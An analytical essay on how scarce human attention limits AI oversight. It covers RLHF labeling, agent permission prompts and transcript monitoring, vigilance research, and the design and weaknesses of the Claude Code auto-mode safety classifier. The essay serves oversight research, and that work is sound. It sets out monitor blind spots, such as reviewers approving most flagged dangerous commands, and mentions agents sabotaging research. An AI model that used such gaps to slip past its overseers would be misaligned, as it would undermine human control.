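# Human attention as the limiting resource in AI oversight

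## What human oversight demands of people's time

Human oversight of AI means people checking what AI systems produce or do, with the power to correct or stop them. Companies rely on it while they train a model, while it is in use, and when they later look for misbehaviour. Lawmakers rely on it too. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people oversee high-risk systems and be able to detect and address anomalies. Naito (2026) points out in *Flow-by-Flow* that such rules presuppose reviewers with the capacity to scrutinize everything they approve, whatever the volume.

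An oversight scheme has a limited attention budget, which is the hours of competent human judgment available to it in a given period. AI systems can generate material for review much faster than an organisation can hire and train people to read it. The central question is which oversight schemes still work when the judgment they depend on is scarce, costly and fallible.

### Where people do the judging

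Human judgment is first used in training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a language model writes two answers to the same request and a person picks the better one. Engineers use many of these choices to train a second model, the reward model, to score any answer. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) gives the usual formula, in which the probability that a person prefers answer 1 to answer 2 is σ(r₁ − r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the two scores and σ is the logistic function, which converts any difference into a number between 0 and 1. The reward model then scores answers in place of the person for the rest of training.

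For a pairwise judgment, an annotator reads a request and two answers, then chooses between the answers. The time this takes depends heavily on the material. The annotators for *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) needed between 10 seconds and 5 minutes per pair, and a team of fewer than 20 produced 2,000 to 3,000 judgments a week at an estimated 10 to 70 cents each. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), which used deliberately hard requests and long answers, a simple choice between two answers took 419 seconds (about seven minutes).

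The need for ratings grows with training more than with use. Once a reward model exists, a million extra users require no new comparisons, but new models and new kinds of task do. Still, roughly 50,000 people generated about 133 million exchanges in eleven months on the human feedback platforms of Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Most of these people could converse freely with the models, so the number of ratings is probably lower. Because each comparison costs money, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) treats choosing which comparisons to request, and from which annotators, as a design problem under a limited annotation budget.

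Approving an AI agent's actions is a different kind of work, made up of many quick decisions. An agent is a model that uses tools to do things like run commands, edit files and send messages. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the company's coding agent, Claude Code, traditionally asked the user for approval before it ran a command or modified a file. (Since August 2026, an automated check has made most of these decisions by default on individual and team plans.) To make each decision, the user has to read a proposed command and judge whether it could do damage, often in the middle of other work. Each decision takes seconds, but the number rises with every step the agent takes. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the number at "dozens or hundreds" of security decisions a day.

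Human oversight is hardest to sustain on long tasks. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), 87% of agents' tool calls on the simplest tasks had some form of human involvement, compared with 67% on highly complex ones. Anthropic attributes this partly to step-by-step approval becoming less practical as the number of steps grows. Many organisations instead limit how many steps an agent takes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a survey by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed agent systems, 68% of which ran at most ten steps before a person intervened.

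Users of Claude Code also change their habits with experience. New users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%, which Anthropic interprets as a sign of active monitoring. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 experienced developers in the summer of 2025. They rarely watched their agents work, and most never sought out an agent's reasoning. The sample is narrow, because 12 of the 17 worked at one company. Still, interruptions don't necessarily show active monitoring, since a developer who only looks occasionally can also interrupt an agent.

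Those developers mostly talked about reviewing finished work. They opened a comparison of the old and new code, went through the changed files, ran tests, and sent problems back to the agent. They then had to reread the change, because an agent asked to fix one thing may alter several others. The number of judgments therefore grows with the amount of work the agents produce, multiplied by the rounds of correction. A thorough check can take far longer than a quick read of a code change. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), human auditors spent 90 minutes of active work on a single research project, with two AI-written audits to help them.

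*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) reports that by November 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. If a person needed one hour to check 5.7 hours of agent work, checking alone would fill the working day.

AI companies also review transcripts, the records of what an agent saw, wrote and did in one run, even when no one has complained. Other models scan the transcripts for signs of misbehaviour, and people read some of those that are flagged. The reader has to reconstruct what the agent was doing and decide whether the flag is right. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents at work at any one time in August 2026. Its monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and staff read about 50 of them, as Pistillo and colleagues report from the company's own disclosures. The number of flags grows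 as agents do more, while the number that people read depends on how many staff the company assigns to the job. In one 2026 search, Anthropic scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that the scan picked out.

Debate is a form of scalable oversight, the family of methods meant to let people supervise AI on work they could not judge unaided. Two AI models argue for opposing answers and a person decides which is right. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), each side had three turns of up to 100 words. The judge therefore read at most about 600 words, then chose between two statements and gave a confidence score from 0 to 100. The study recruited 507 human judges across five set-ups. In the basic debate, judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% beforehand to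 57.6% afterwards, where guessing would give 50%.

Every disputed question needs its own debate, so the number of judgments still grows with use, but debate theorists try to limit the work each one takes. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) describes the basic idea, in which the debaters break a hard problem into smaller ones until they reach a piece simple enough for a person to judge directly. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) measure the judge's effort as the number of bits the judge must read. In their cross-examination protocol, one debater writes out every step of a computation and the other points to a single step as wrong. The judge checks only that step. For a computation by a circuit of s logic gates, the judge reads at most log₂(s) + 3 bits: log₂(s) to identify the disputed gate, one for its claimed output,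 and two for its inputs. The limit is about 23 bits for a million gates and about 33 for a billion.

These theorems assume an idealised judge who never errs on the one step that matters, and a bit in a logic circuit is much easier to judge than a disputed claim about, say, a drug trial. An earlier result, in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), needs only a constant amount of human judgment for computations of any polynomial length, but assumes that the debaters can predict human judgments very accurately. It leaves open what happens when the human judgments are sometimes wrong.

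### Hours and catches

Two formulas describe what any of these schemes costs and what it delivers:

Reviewer hours = items × share reviewed × minutes per item ÷ 60

Expected catches = bad items × share of bad items reviewed × catch rate

The catch rate is the share of bad items given to a reviewer that the reviewer stops or reports. An example with invented figures shows how the quantities are related.

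Suppose a company's agents take 10,000 actions a week and 20 of them are harmful. The base rate, the share of all actions that are harmful, is then 0.2%. An automated check escalates 500 actions (5%), meaning it passes them to a person for review. These include 16 of the 20 harmful actions (80%), and the other 484 are false alarms, harmless actions flagged as harmful. At three minutes per action, the review takes 25 hours, about 24 of them spent on false alarms. A reviewer with a catch rate of 75% would be expected to catch 12 of the 16 harmful actions. Eight harmful actions would then get through, four because the check never escalated them and four because the reviewer approved them.

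The automated check in this example is quite good and wrongly flags fewer than 5% of harmless actions. But harmless actions are so common that they still make up 97% of what reaches the reviewer, who therefore spends most of the week approving them. Almost any scheme produces this result when harmful actions are rare.

Changing one figure at a time is instructive:

| Invented scenario | Reviewer hours | Harmful actions | Expected catches |
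|---|---|---|---|
| Review the 500 escalated actions | 25 | 20 | 12 |
| Review 500 actions picked at random | 25 | 20 | 0.75 |
| Review all 10,000 actions | 500 | 20 | 15 |
| Twice as many actions, same hours, half the escalations read | 25 | 40 | 12 |

Random sampling is nearly useless for stopping rare harms, though it can help estimate how common they are. Reviewing everything takes twenty times as much time and catches only three more harmful actions. When the agents' activity doubles but review hours stay fixed, reviewers catch the same number of harmful actions, while the number that get through rises from 8 to 28. A company that counted only catches would not notice the increase.

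Naito's published model is a counterpart to both formulas. When the number of outputs times the review time each one needs exceeds the available capacity, reviewers skip some outputs or check each less thoroughly, and more errors escape either way. The catch rate in the catches formula therefore depends on the minutes in the hours formula. Naito cites evidence from patent offices, where promotions that cut an examiner's hours per application led to less searching, more grants, and patents of lower average validity. Halving the three minutes in the example would cut the calculated review time by 12.5 hours, but reviewers would probably catch fewer errors.

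How much human review a system needs depends on more than its accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy when working alone differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach a reliability target of 76%, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's.

### Three kinds of scarcity

The most obvious shortage is time. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, observes that one person may be able to supervise one agent in detail but not hundreds, so people must decide which agents deserve scrutiny and when an interruption is worthwhile. Hiring more reviewers helps for a while. In Naito's model, if the review load grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers delays the point at which the load exceeds capacity by only 2.6 years. The alternative is to slow the flow of requests.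 *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum sustainable load per reviewer and, when requests exceed it, delaying them, pausing low-priority agents or adding staff.

A shortage of expertise is harder to fix with money, because the extra people must be able to tell good work from bad. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a controlled study in which 36 participants oversaw a coding agent and felt confident while missing defects that produced no visible error. They had run generic checks that were unlikely to expose those defects, and spending more hours on the same checks would not have caught many more. Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect even experts to struggle to evaluate the outputs of advanced systems directly. That difficulty motivates both debate and sandwiching, a type of experiment in which non-experts supervise a model that knows more than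 they do.

Attention can also run short within the hours a company has paid for. People watching for rare events over a long period detect fewer of them as time passes, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. People also check a system less when it has usually been right, which is called automation complacency. With permission prompts, the familiar form of the problem is approval fatigue, the habit of approving requests after seeing many harmless ones. Anthropic tested this with paid testers, who each saw one clearly dangerous command among ordinary prompts. They blocked about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

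If reviewers catch a smaller share of dangerous actions as their load rises, escalating more actions to them can make a system less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who is perfectly reliable for a set number of reviews and then gets steadily worse. With that number set at 25, 57% of the dangerous actions got through when the reviewer saw all 125 test actions, and 42% got through when the reviewer saw 64% of them. Turan assumed the shape of the fatigue curve, so the percentages are weak evidence about real reviewers, but escalating more actions would let more dangerous ones through whenever the reviewer's reliability fell steeply enough to outweigh the extra coverage.

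An organisation cannot see such a decline in its approval logs, because careful and reflexive approvals look the same there. It has to run seeded tests, placing known bad items in the reviewer's queue and counting how many the reviewer stops. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends tracking that count alongside the age of the queue, the time spent on each item, and the number of approvals per hour.

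## Vigilance and automation complacency in laboratory and cockpit studies

Since the 1940s, psychologists have run experiments that amount to seeded tests. They put a person in front of a display, insert signals at known times, and count how many the person reports. These experiments show what share of rare signals people catch when they have to keep watching for them.

### The clock test

Vigilance research began during the Second World War, when British airborne radar observers hunted German submarines over the Bay of Biscay. The observers missed more blips the longer they watched, even though they had long training and every reason to try hard. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a National Academies chapter on the monitoring work of tank crews.

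Mackworth's display resembled a clock with one hand, which moved in steady single steps and occasionally jumped a double step. The participants, British military personnel, had to report the double steps. In a two-hour session, their accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and then declined more slowly.

Other laboratories found the same vigilance decrement, though their observers started at different detection rates. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, review 75 years of this research and reproduce three early curves, all from tasks with about 30 signals an hour. One group's detection rate fell from about 85% to 75%. The other two groups fell from roughly 70% to just above 50%, one over 80 minutes and the other over two hours.

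The National Academies chapter cites a 1974 estimate that at least half of the loss in vigilance occurs within 15 minutes and all of it within 20 to 35 minutes. Turan's simulated reviewer, by contrast, performed perfectly for a set number of reviews, then got worse. If real reviewers resemble Mackworth's observers, shifts have to be very short to avoid the decline.

The effect of harder tasks is less clear. In 1963 Jerison asked people to monitor three displays at once and found that detection fell from the first signal. Adams and colleagues had people watch between 6 and 36 sources and found little or no decline over several hours, though performance was far from perfect throughout. Loeb and colleagues later found that extra mental demand helps only up to a fairly low level, beyond which the decline returns. Reading an AI agent's code takes more thought than watching a clock hand, so Mackworth's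 curve may not apply directly. The bigger problem in such work could be a mediocre catch rate from the start.

### Why detections fall

In one family of explanations, each judgment draws on a limited mental reserve, and continuous watching uses it up faster than it recovers. There is good evidence that watching is hard work. The National Academies chapter describes an experiment in which people's adrenaline and noradrenaline rose during both a quiet vigilance task and a hectic task with buttons, levers and pedals. People generally rate vigilance tasks as more demanding than mental arithmetic, and in one study their reported fatigue rose by 120% over 40 minutes.

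Underload theories attribute the decrement to how little happens during the task, which lets alertness drop or the mind wander. This explanation fits Mackworth's finding that a telephone call during the session could reduce or remove the decrement, since a call is unlikely to restore a depleted reserve. It fits the workload ratings less well.

Observers may also see the signals as well as ever but become less willing to report them. Signal detection theory separates these possibilities. It assumes that every item gives the observer some impression of suspiciousness, that real signals give stronger impressions on average, and that the observer reports anything above a threshold. Let H be the share of signals reported, F the share of non-signals wrongly reported, and z the function that converts a proportion into standard deviations on the normal curve. Then:

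Sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Threshold: c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

Suppose an observer reports 84% of signals and 2.3% of non-signals. Then z(H) is 1 and z(F) is −2, so d′ is 3 and c is 0.5. If the observer grows more cautious and c rises to 1 while d′ stays at 3, detections fall to 69% and false alarms to 0.6%. The observer now misses almost twice as many signals, despite being just as able to tell signals from non-signals.

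In 1978, Craig suggested that this kind of shift happens because people start a session by overestimating how common signals are, then report fewer until the number of reports roughly matches the number of signals. An analysis of 30 published studies supported the idea. On this account, part of the decrement is a sensible response to a low base rate.

Observers may also stop looking for a while. In 1963 Jerison and Pickett proposed that people repeatedly decide whether to watch the display. If other things also need attention, it can be rational to watch a screen where little happens less closely, unless missing the rare signal would have serious consequences.

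Psychologists have argued for sixty years, as Klein and Feltmate recount, about how much of the decline in vigilance comes from a stricter threshold and how much from a loss of sensitivity. In 1977 Swets concluded that a stricter threshold often accounts for the whole decline, and that when sensitivity did fall significantly, it fell by about 20%. But in 1995 See and colleagues combined 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies and found losses of sensitivity in a wide range of tasks. The average effect size was 0.73 (the fall divided by the typical random variation in scores), though effects varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.75.

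Thomson and colleagues replied in 2016 that much of the apparent loss could be a statistical artefact. In the example above, with 100 non-signals, the observer would make about two false alarms early on and perhaps one later, a change too small to measure reliably. If the count happened to stay at two while detections fell, the formula would show a loss of sensitivity that had not occurred.

Klein and Feltmate think Thomson and colleagues ignored large parts of the literature, and they reject the idea that sensitivity never falls. But some of the newest evidence supports lapses, periods in which the observer doesn't respond at all. McCarley and Yamani (2021) found lower sensitivity, a stricter threshold and more lapses in the same data. When Román-Caballero and colleagues applied the method to a large data set in 2022, they found evidence of lapses instead of lost sensitivity.

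A manager can encourage an overcautious reviewer to report more, though this will also produce more false alarms. Encouragement won't help a reviewer who has stopped reading and probably needs a break or a different task.

### Monitoring a machine that is usually right

Mackworth's participants had no automated detector to help them, but in much of AI oversight an automated check runs first and a person is supposed to notice what it misses. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, studied a similar arrangement in a flight simulation on a personal computer. Over four 30-minute sessions, forty people did a manual tracking task and managed the fuel while an automated routine monitored for system malfunctions. They also had to catch any malfunctions the routine missed.

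The routine's reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants in the constant-reliability groups were substantially worse at detecting the routine's failures than those in the changing-reliability groups. When monitoring was the only task, however, participants detected the failures very efficiently, and the routine's reliability made no difference.

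This is the classic demonstration of automation complacency, and it suggests that the lapses came more from reallocated attention than from tiredness. People given three tasks seem to have neglected the one that appeared to run without them. The word "complacency" is a little unfair to them, because they had other work to do. A developer who approves an agent's commands while doing other work is in a similar position.

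Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automating an industrial process can expand the problems with human operators instead of eliminating them. The first irony, as *The ironies of human factors* (2025) summarises it, is that the operator's contribution becomes more crucial as the control system becomes more advanced. Automation takes over the routine work and leaves people to handle abnormal conditions, which are often the hardest part.

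To take over in an emergency, an operator needs skill and an up-to-date picture of the process. Skill develops through use and feedback, and automation removes much of both. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the plant was doing. Because this picture takes time to build, an operator who has to step in quickly must act on minimal information.

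Bainbridge cited Mackworth's work to argue that even a highly motivated person cannot effectively monitor a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. *Ironies of automation* (2020), a blog post on Bainbridge's paper, applies this passage to drivers who must take over from self-driving cars. If people cannot monitor the display, an automatic alarm has to do it, but somebody must then notice when the alarm fails.

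Mackworth's observers lost about a tenth of their accuracy in half an hour, and observers in the other early studies still detected more than half of the signals at the end. Bainbridge's claim that such monitoring is humanly impossible is therefore stronger than the data support. Human monitors can provide some protection, but a safety plan shouldn't assume they catch nearly everything.

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the later research on complacency and automation bias, which means following a machine's suggestion when other available evidence contradicts it. Automation bias leads to errors of omission, where people miss a problem because the machine did not flag it, and errors of commission, where they act on bad advice. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that complacency and bias overlap and that attention is central to both.

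They found that complacency occurs in experts as well as novices, and that simple practice doesn't overcome it. Automation bias also affects both groups, including radiologists who read scans with AI advice, and it can affect teams as well as individuals. Neither training nor instructions prevent it. Expertise helps people judge what they examine, but experts can still fail to examine something. An organisation therefore shouldn't expect to solve the problem by hiring more experienced reviewers or reminding its current ones to stay alert.

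### Rare targets and fresh observers

People can also miss rare targets when they aren't tired and have no machine to rely on. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner showed this in 2005 with a simulated baggage-screening task. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that the miss rate rose fourfold when they cut the share of images containing a target from 50% to 1%.

Screening work differs from the clock test, where a double step lasts only a moment and an observer who looks away misses it. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that in screening, a complex image stays in view until the expert chooses to move on.

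When almost every bag is harmless, "nothing here" is almost always the right answer, and people learn to give it sooner. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes how searchers who rarely see a target inspect fewer objects in each image and become more reluctant to report one. Habit can also contribute to missed targets, because a person who has pressed the same button many times may press it again before thinking. People can catch some of these slips if they get a chance to correct their last answer.

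Experiments by Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, show why fatigue is a poor explanation for missing rare targets. In the first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among shapes like the letter L. The T appeared in 10% of 250 displays, which took roughly a quarter of an hour in total. The students found more of these rare targets when the experimenters lengthened the block by adding 50 displays with more frequent targets and feedback. If fatigue had been the main cause of the misses, the longer block should have produced more of them.

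The effect could also help explain why Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands even early in a session. But permission prompts differ from pictures in many ways, and the testers may also have trusted the agent.

People are most likely to miss extremely rare targets. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a screening game with 78 kinds of illegal item. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15%. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014), the research paper on these data, reports a logarithmic relationship between an item's frequency and its detection rate, so the detection rate falls by roughly the same number of percentage points with each tenfold drop in frequency.

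The frequency of each kind of illegal item mattered, even though players were finding other kinds. A person who reads dozens of flagged transcripts a week may therefore still be badly prepared for a kind of misbehaviour that appears once a year.

Researchers have reproduced the rare-target effect, in which people miss more targets when targets are rare, in searches for simple letters and among trained radiologists and airport security officers, but its size varies. Untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets that appear in at most a tenth of displays, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. But *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* reports a lesion-search experiment in which rarity did not increase misses, even among novices. The task may have been too easy, since people made few errors overall. If so, making problems easier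 to see could reduce reviewers' misses more than asking them to search harder.

### Remedies that researchers have tested

Some remedies work well in the laboratory, but few of them work against every kind of lapse.

| Remedy | Task | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| A half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on performance | Clock test | Reduced or removed the decline | Klein and Feltmate |
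| Urging people to be especially attentive | Clock test | No effect | Klein and Feltmate |
| A 30-second interruption every five minutes | Clock-like display plus light flashes | Much smaller decline | Klein and Feltmate |
| Reliability that changes every ten minutes | Flight simulation | Better detection than with constant reliability | Parasuraman and colleagues |
| A forced delay before answering | Search for rare targets | Rare targets still suffered | Becker and colleagues |
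| Video recording of the searchers | Search for rare targets | Better detection overall, same penalty for rarity | Becker and colleagues |
| A second searcher | Search for rare targets | Mixed results | Becker and colleagues |

Short breaks seem a worthwhile way to counter the vigilance decrement, since a 30-second pause after every five minutes of work would use only about 9% of a reviewer's time. Varying the reliability of an automated check is harder to justify, because it requires making the check worse some of the time.

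Breaks are unlikely to do much about the rare-target effect, which doesn't depend on long hours. Attempts to make people search more thoroughly have mostly disappointed too. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* reports that even showing people which parts of the display they had not yet looked at did not help. Rewards have had more success. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that rewarding some targets more than others helped people find rare ones quickly and accurately, although rarity still influenced the search more than reward did.

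Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, and only one increased the detection of rare targets. For that one, they interrupted the search with a burst of displays in which targets were common, and told people after each answer whether they had been right. People then found more rare targets in the rest of the task but also raised more false alarms. Becker and colleagues found that scattering known targets through the session worked about as well as a burst, without a measurable rise in false alarms.

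Airports already do something similar with Threat Image Projection, which many countries require. The system inserts pictures of weapons or explosives into X-ray images of real luggage and notifies screeners when they have found one. Managers mainly use the results for training and to spot screeners whose performance has dropped. The experiments suggest that the inserted images may also improve detection directly.

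In Becker and colleagues' third experiment, thirty-two students searched for two kinds of target while a camera tracked their eyes. The experimenters seeded one kind four times as often as the other. The students detected 68.0% of the real targets without seeds and 75.6% with them. With seeds, they did not inspect significantly more of each display, but they looked sooner at shapes that resembled the frequently seeded target. In a final experiment, the researchers traced the benefit to people's belief that such targets were common and concluded that feedback alone did not explain it.

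Seeds take up attention, however. This experiment used 50 seeded displays for every 150 real ones. A reviewer with a backlog and time for only 200 items could read 200 real ones at a catch rate of 68.0%, or 150 real ones and 50 seeds at 75.6%. The seeded queue would produce about 17% fewer real catches. If the catch rate rose by the same amount, seeds would increase the number of real catches only if they made up less than about a tenth of the queue, and it isn't clear that so few would raise the rate as much. A small number can still be worth including to measure the catch rate.

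Seeding also depends on knowing what to seed. In Becker and colleagues' second experiment, with 160 students, those who saw only one of the two targets among the seeds got no better at finding the other. An AI company can plant examples of misbehaviour it has already seen or imagined, but this result gives little reason to expect that doing so will help its reviewers spot new kinds. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that seeding images with known cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image.

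Changing the question has had the most striking effect. Taylor and colleagues asked people to pick the item that most resembled the target, instead of saying whether a target was present, and people no longer did worse when targets were rare. The drawback is that people then pick something from every display, even when it contains no target. Gillies and Kosovicheva tried to solve this by adding a second step, in which people decided whether the item they had picked was a target, but people again did worse with rare targets at that step.

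## Permission prompts in Claude Code

Coding agents put software developers in much the same position as the observers in those experiments. A developer using Claude Code may see a long run of harmless requests with an occasional dangerous one. In August 2026 Anthropic published a large test of how often people stop the dangerous ones. The same article announced that an automated check would take over most approvals, so the test also served as an argument for that change.

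### How the agent asks

Each action Claude Code takes, such as reading a file or running a command, is a separate tool call. In March 2026, Claude Code still asked the user by default to approve every file change and command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*.

A user who tires of the prompts can tell the program not to ask again, write "allow rules" that approve certain commands in advance, or switch to another permission mode. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists six:

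| Mode | What runs without a prompt |
|---|---|
| Manual | Reading files |
| Accept edits | Reading and editing files, and common file commands such as copying and moving |
| Plan | Reading, plus commands that the automated check allows; normally no edits until the user approves a plan |
| Auto | Everything, subject to the automated check |
| Don't ask | Only actions approved in advance; the program refuses the rest |
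| Bypass permissions | Almost everything, with no check |

By November 2026, Anthropic had made auto mode the usual starting mode on every plan, for sessions in a terminal or in the code editor VS Code. Companies can turn it off, and users can return to manual approval at any time.

### How the automated check works

In auto mode, Claude Code first applies the user's rules, except allow rules broad enough to let the agent run any code, since commands covered by those rules would run unchecked. It then allows read-only actions and most edits to files in the project folder, which developers can review later through version control. It sends nearly everything else to a classifier, a separate AI model that allows or blocks each action.

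The classifier works in two stages. The first stage answers only yes or no and is instructed to block when in doubt. In Anthropic's March tests, it wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. Blocked actions go to a second stage, where the model reasons before it decides. Adding this stage cut the false-alarm rate to 0.4% but raised the miss rate to 17%. Anthropic could have used the first stage alone, but it would have stopped the agent on about one in twelve harmless actions.

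The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to approve an action, and removes the output of the agent's tools so that hostile instructions hidden in a web page can't reach the classifier directly. A separate filter scans incoming material for such instructions and warns the agent. These omissions sometimes leave the classifier without facts it needs. For example, if an agent proposes to cancel a computing job by its number, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked the number up or invented it.

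By default the classifier blocks actions such as running code downloaded from the internet, sending sensitive data to outsiders, changing live systems, deleting cloud storage in bulk, and disabling tests that guard security. Users can lift many of these blocks in conversation, but they have to name the action and the detail that makes it dangerous. For example, to let the agent overwrite the history of a shared branch, the user has to say which branch it can force-push to, not just "you can force-push".

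Most blocks don't interrupt the user. The agent learns which rule it broke and looks for a safer way to do the job, while the blocked action goes into a list the user can consult. Auto mode pauses after three blocks in a row or twenty in one session, and permission prompts return until the user approves the action in question. If the agent is running unattended, the blocked action doesn't run and the agent carries on.

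At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, an agent would need to take about 5,000 harmless actions to accumulate twenty mistaken blocks, although mistakes probably come in clusters. Anthropic says repeated blocks usually happen because the classifier lacks information about the user's systems. People see fewer prompts than before. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an Anthropic article about three customers, reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default.

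### The test with 1,053 paid testers

For the August study, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and had them work with the agent in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm, because only the text of the prompt had changed. Anthropic compared the testers' decisions with the classifier's on the same commands.

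The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%) and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reported that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers blocked 6 that the classifier allowed. The rest of the table follows by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
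| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Using the testers and the classifier together would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone, and people would have had to answer every prompt to gain those six. The testers caught 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of the 116 it missed. If their misses had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of those 116. Commands that got past the classifier were apparently harder for people to catch too, so a company can't estimate the protection from two reviewers by multiplying their miss rates.

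The testers' catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. The relative fall was much steeper than the vigilance decrement in Mackworth's clock test, but fatigue explains only a small part of the misses. If the testers had kept up their early rate, they would have blocked about 179 commands instead of 143, and 874 would still have got through. Shorter sessions or regular breaks would have helped only a little.

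Anthropic did not report how it chose when the dangerous command would appear. If people who clicked quickly were more likely to reach 50 prompts than people who read carefully, some of the apparent decline would reflect who was still being tested at that point.

Because each tester saw only one dangerous command, the study also can't show how much individuals differ. Everyone might catch about one dangerous command in seven, or one person in seven might catch nearly all of them while the others catch none. In the second case, a company could find the good reviewers and give them the important decisions. Showing each tester several dangerous commands would have helped to distinguish these possibilities.

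Anthropic also did not report how often the testers refused harmless commands. Ordinary users of Claude Code reject about 3% of all prompts, most of which are presumably harmless. Late in a session, the testers rejected about 5% of clearly dangerous commands. The two groups are different, but the similar rates suggest that a late approval was almost no evidence that a command was safe.

This is a problem for the rule that returns control to the user after repeated blocks. Testers approved 800 of the 937 commands the classifier blocked. If users treat the resulting prompt like any other, they will approve most of the dangerous actions the classifier has just stopped. They may well look more carefully at a rare prompt that follows several blocks, but the study did not test such prompts.

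### Approvals in everyday use

Users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% that Anthropic reported in March. Anthropic takes the high rate as a sign that many people click without reading. The rate alone is weak evidence of this, since even a perfect reviewer would approve 99.8% of commands if one in 500 were dangerous.

Users' settings are more revealing. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written an allow rule for shell commands, and the share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Five percent of active users allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed general-purpose tools such as Python, which is nearly the same thing because a Python program can run other commands. At some point, 62% of users had bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

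Users can't refuse a prompt they never see, so manual approval probably protected them less in practice than the testers' 13.6% suggests, at least if they had broad allow rules. For many people, the realistic alternative to auto mode was therefore no review at all.

Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy gives a more favourable account of this change. It found that experienced users approve more actions automatically and interrupt more often. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Across all users, Claude Code's longest stretches of uninterrupted work nearly doubled in about three months, from under 25 minutes to over 45. Anthropic concluded that people need to be in a position to intervene when it matters, and that legally requiring them to approve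 every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer.

The August results support the second half of that conclusion. The first half depends on whether people intervene when it matters, which the study's figures on interruptions don't establish. Claude sorted 500,000 interruptions by their apparent cause. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), or because Claude was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Some of these interruptions may have prevented damage, but stopping a dangerous action was not among the common reasons listed.

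The same study found that on complex tasks Claude stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. Anthropic called these pauses an important form of oversight and encouraged other developers to train models to make them. Auto mode, however, nudges Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions, unless the user's instructions call for them. The mode saves attention partly by removing some of the pauses that Anthropic recommended six months earlier.

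### Weak points in the evidence

Anthropic sells Claude Code and benefits when customers let it run for longer, which is a reason to look closely at the study's design. Still, the gap between 13.6% and 89% is too large for most flaws to explain. The testers had no code of their own at risk, and developers protecting a real database might read more carefully. But the testers also knew they were being evaluated, which probably made them more attentive than usual. Even if real developers caught four times as many as the testers did, they would catch only about 54%.

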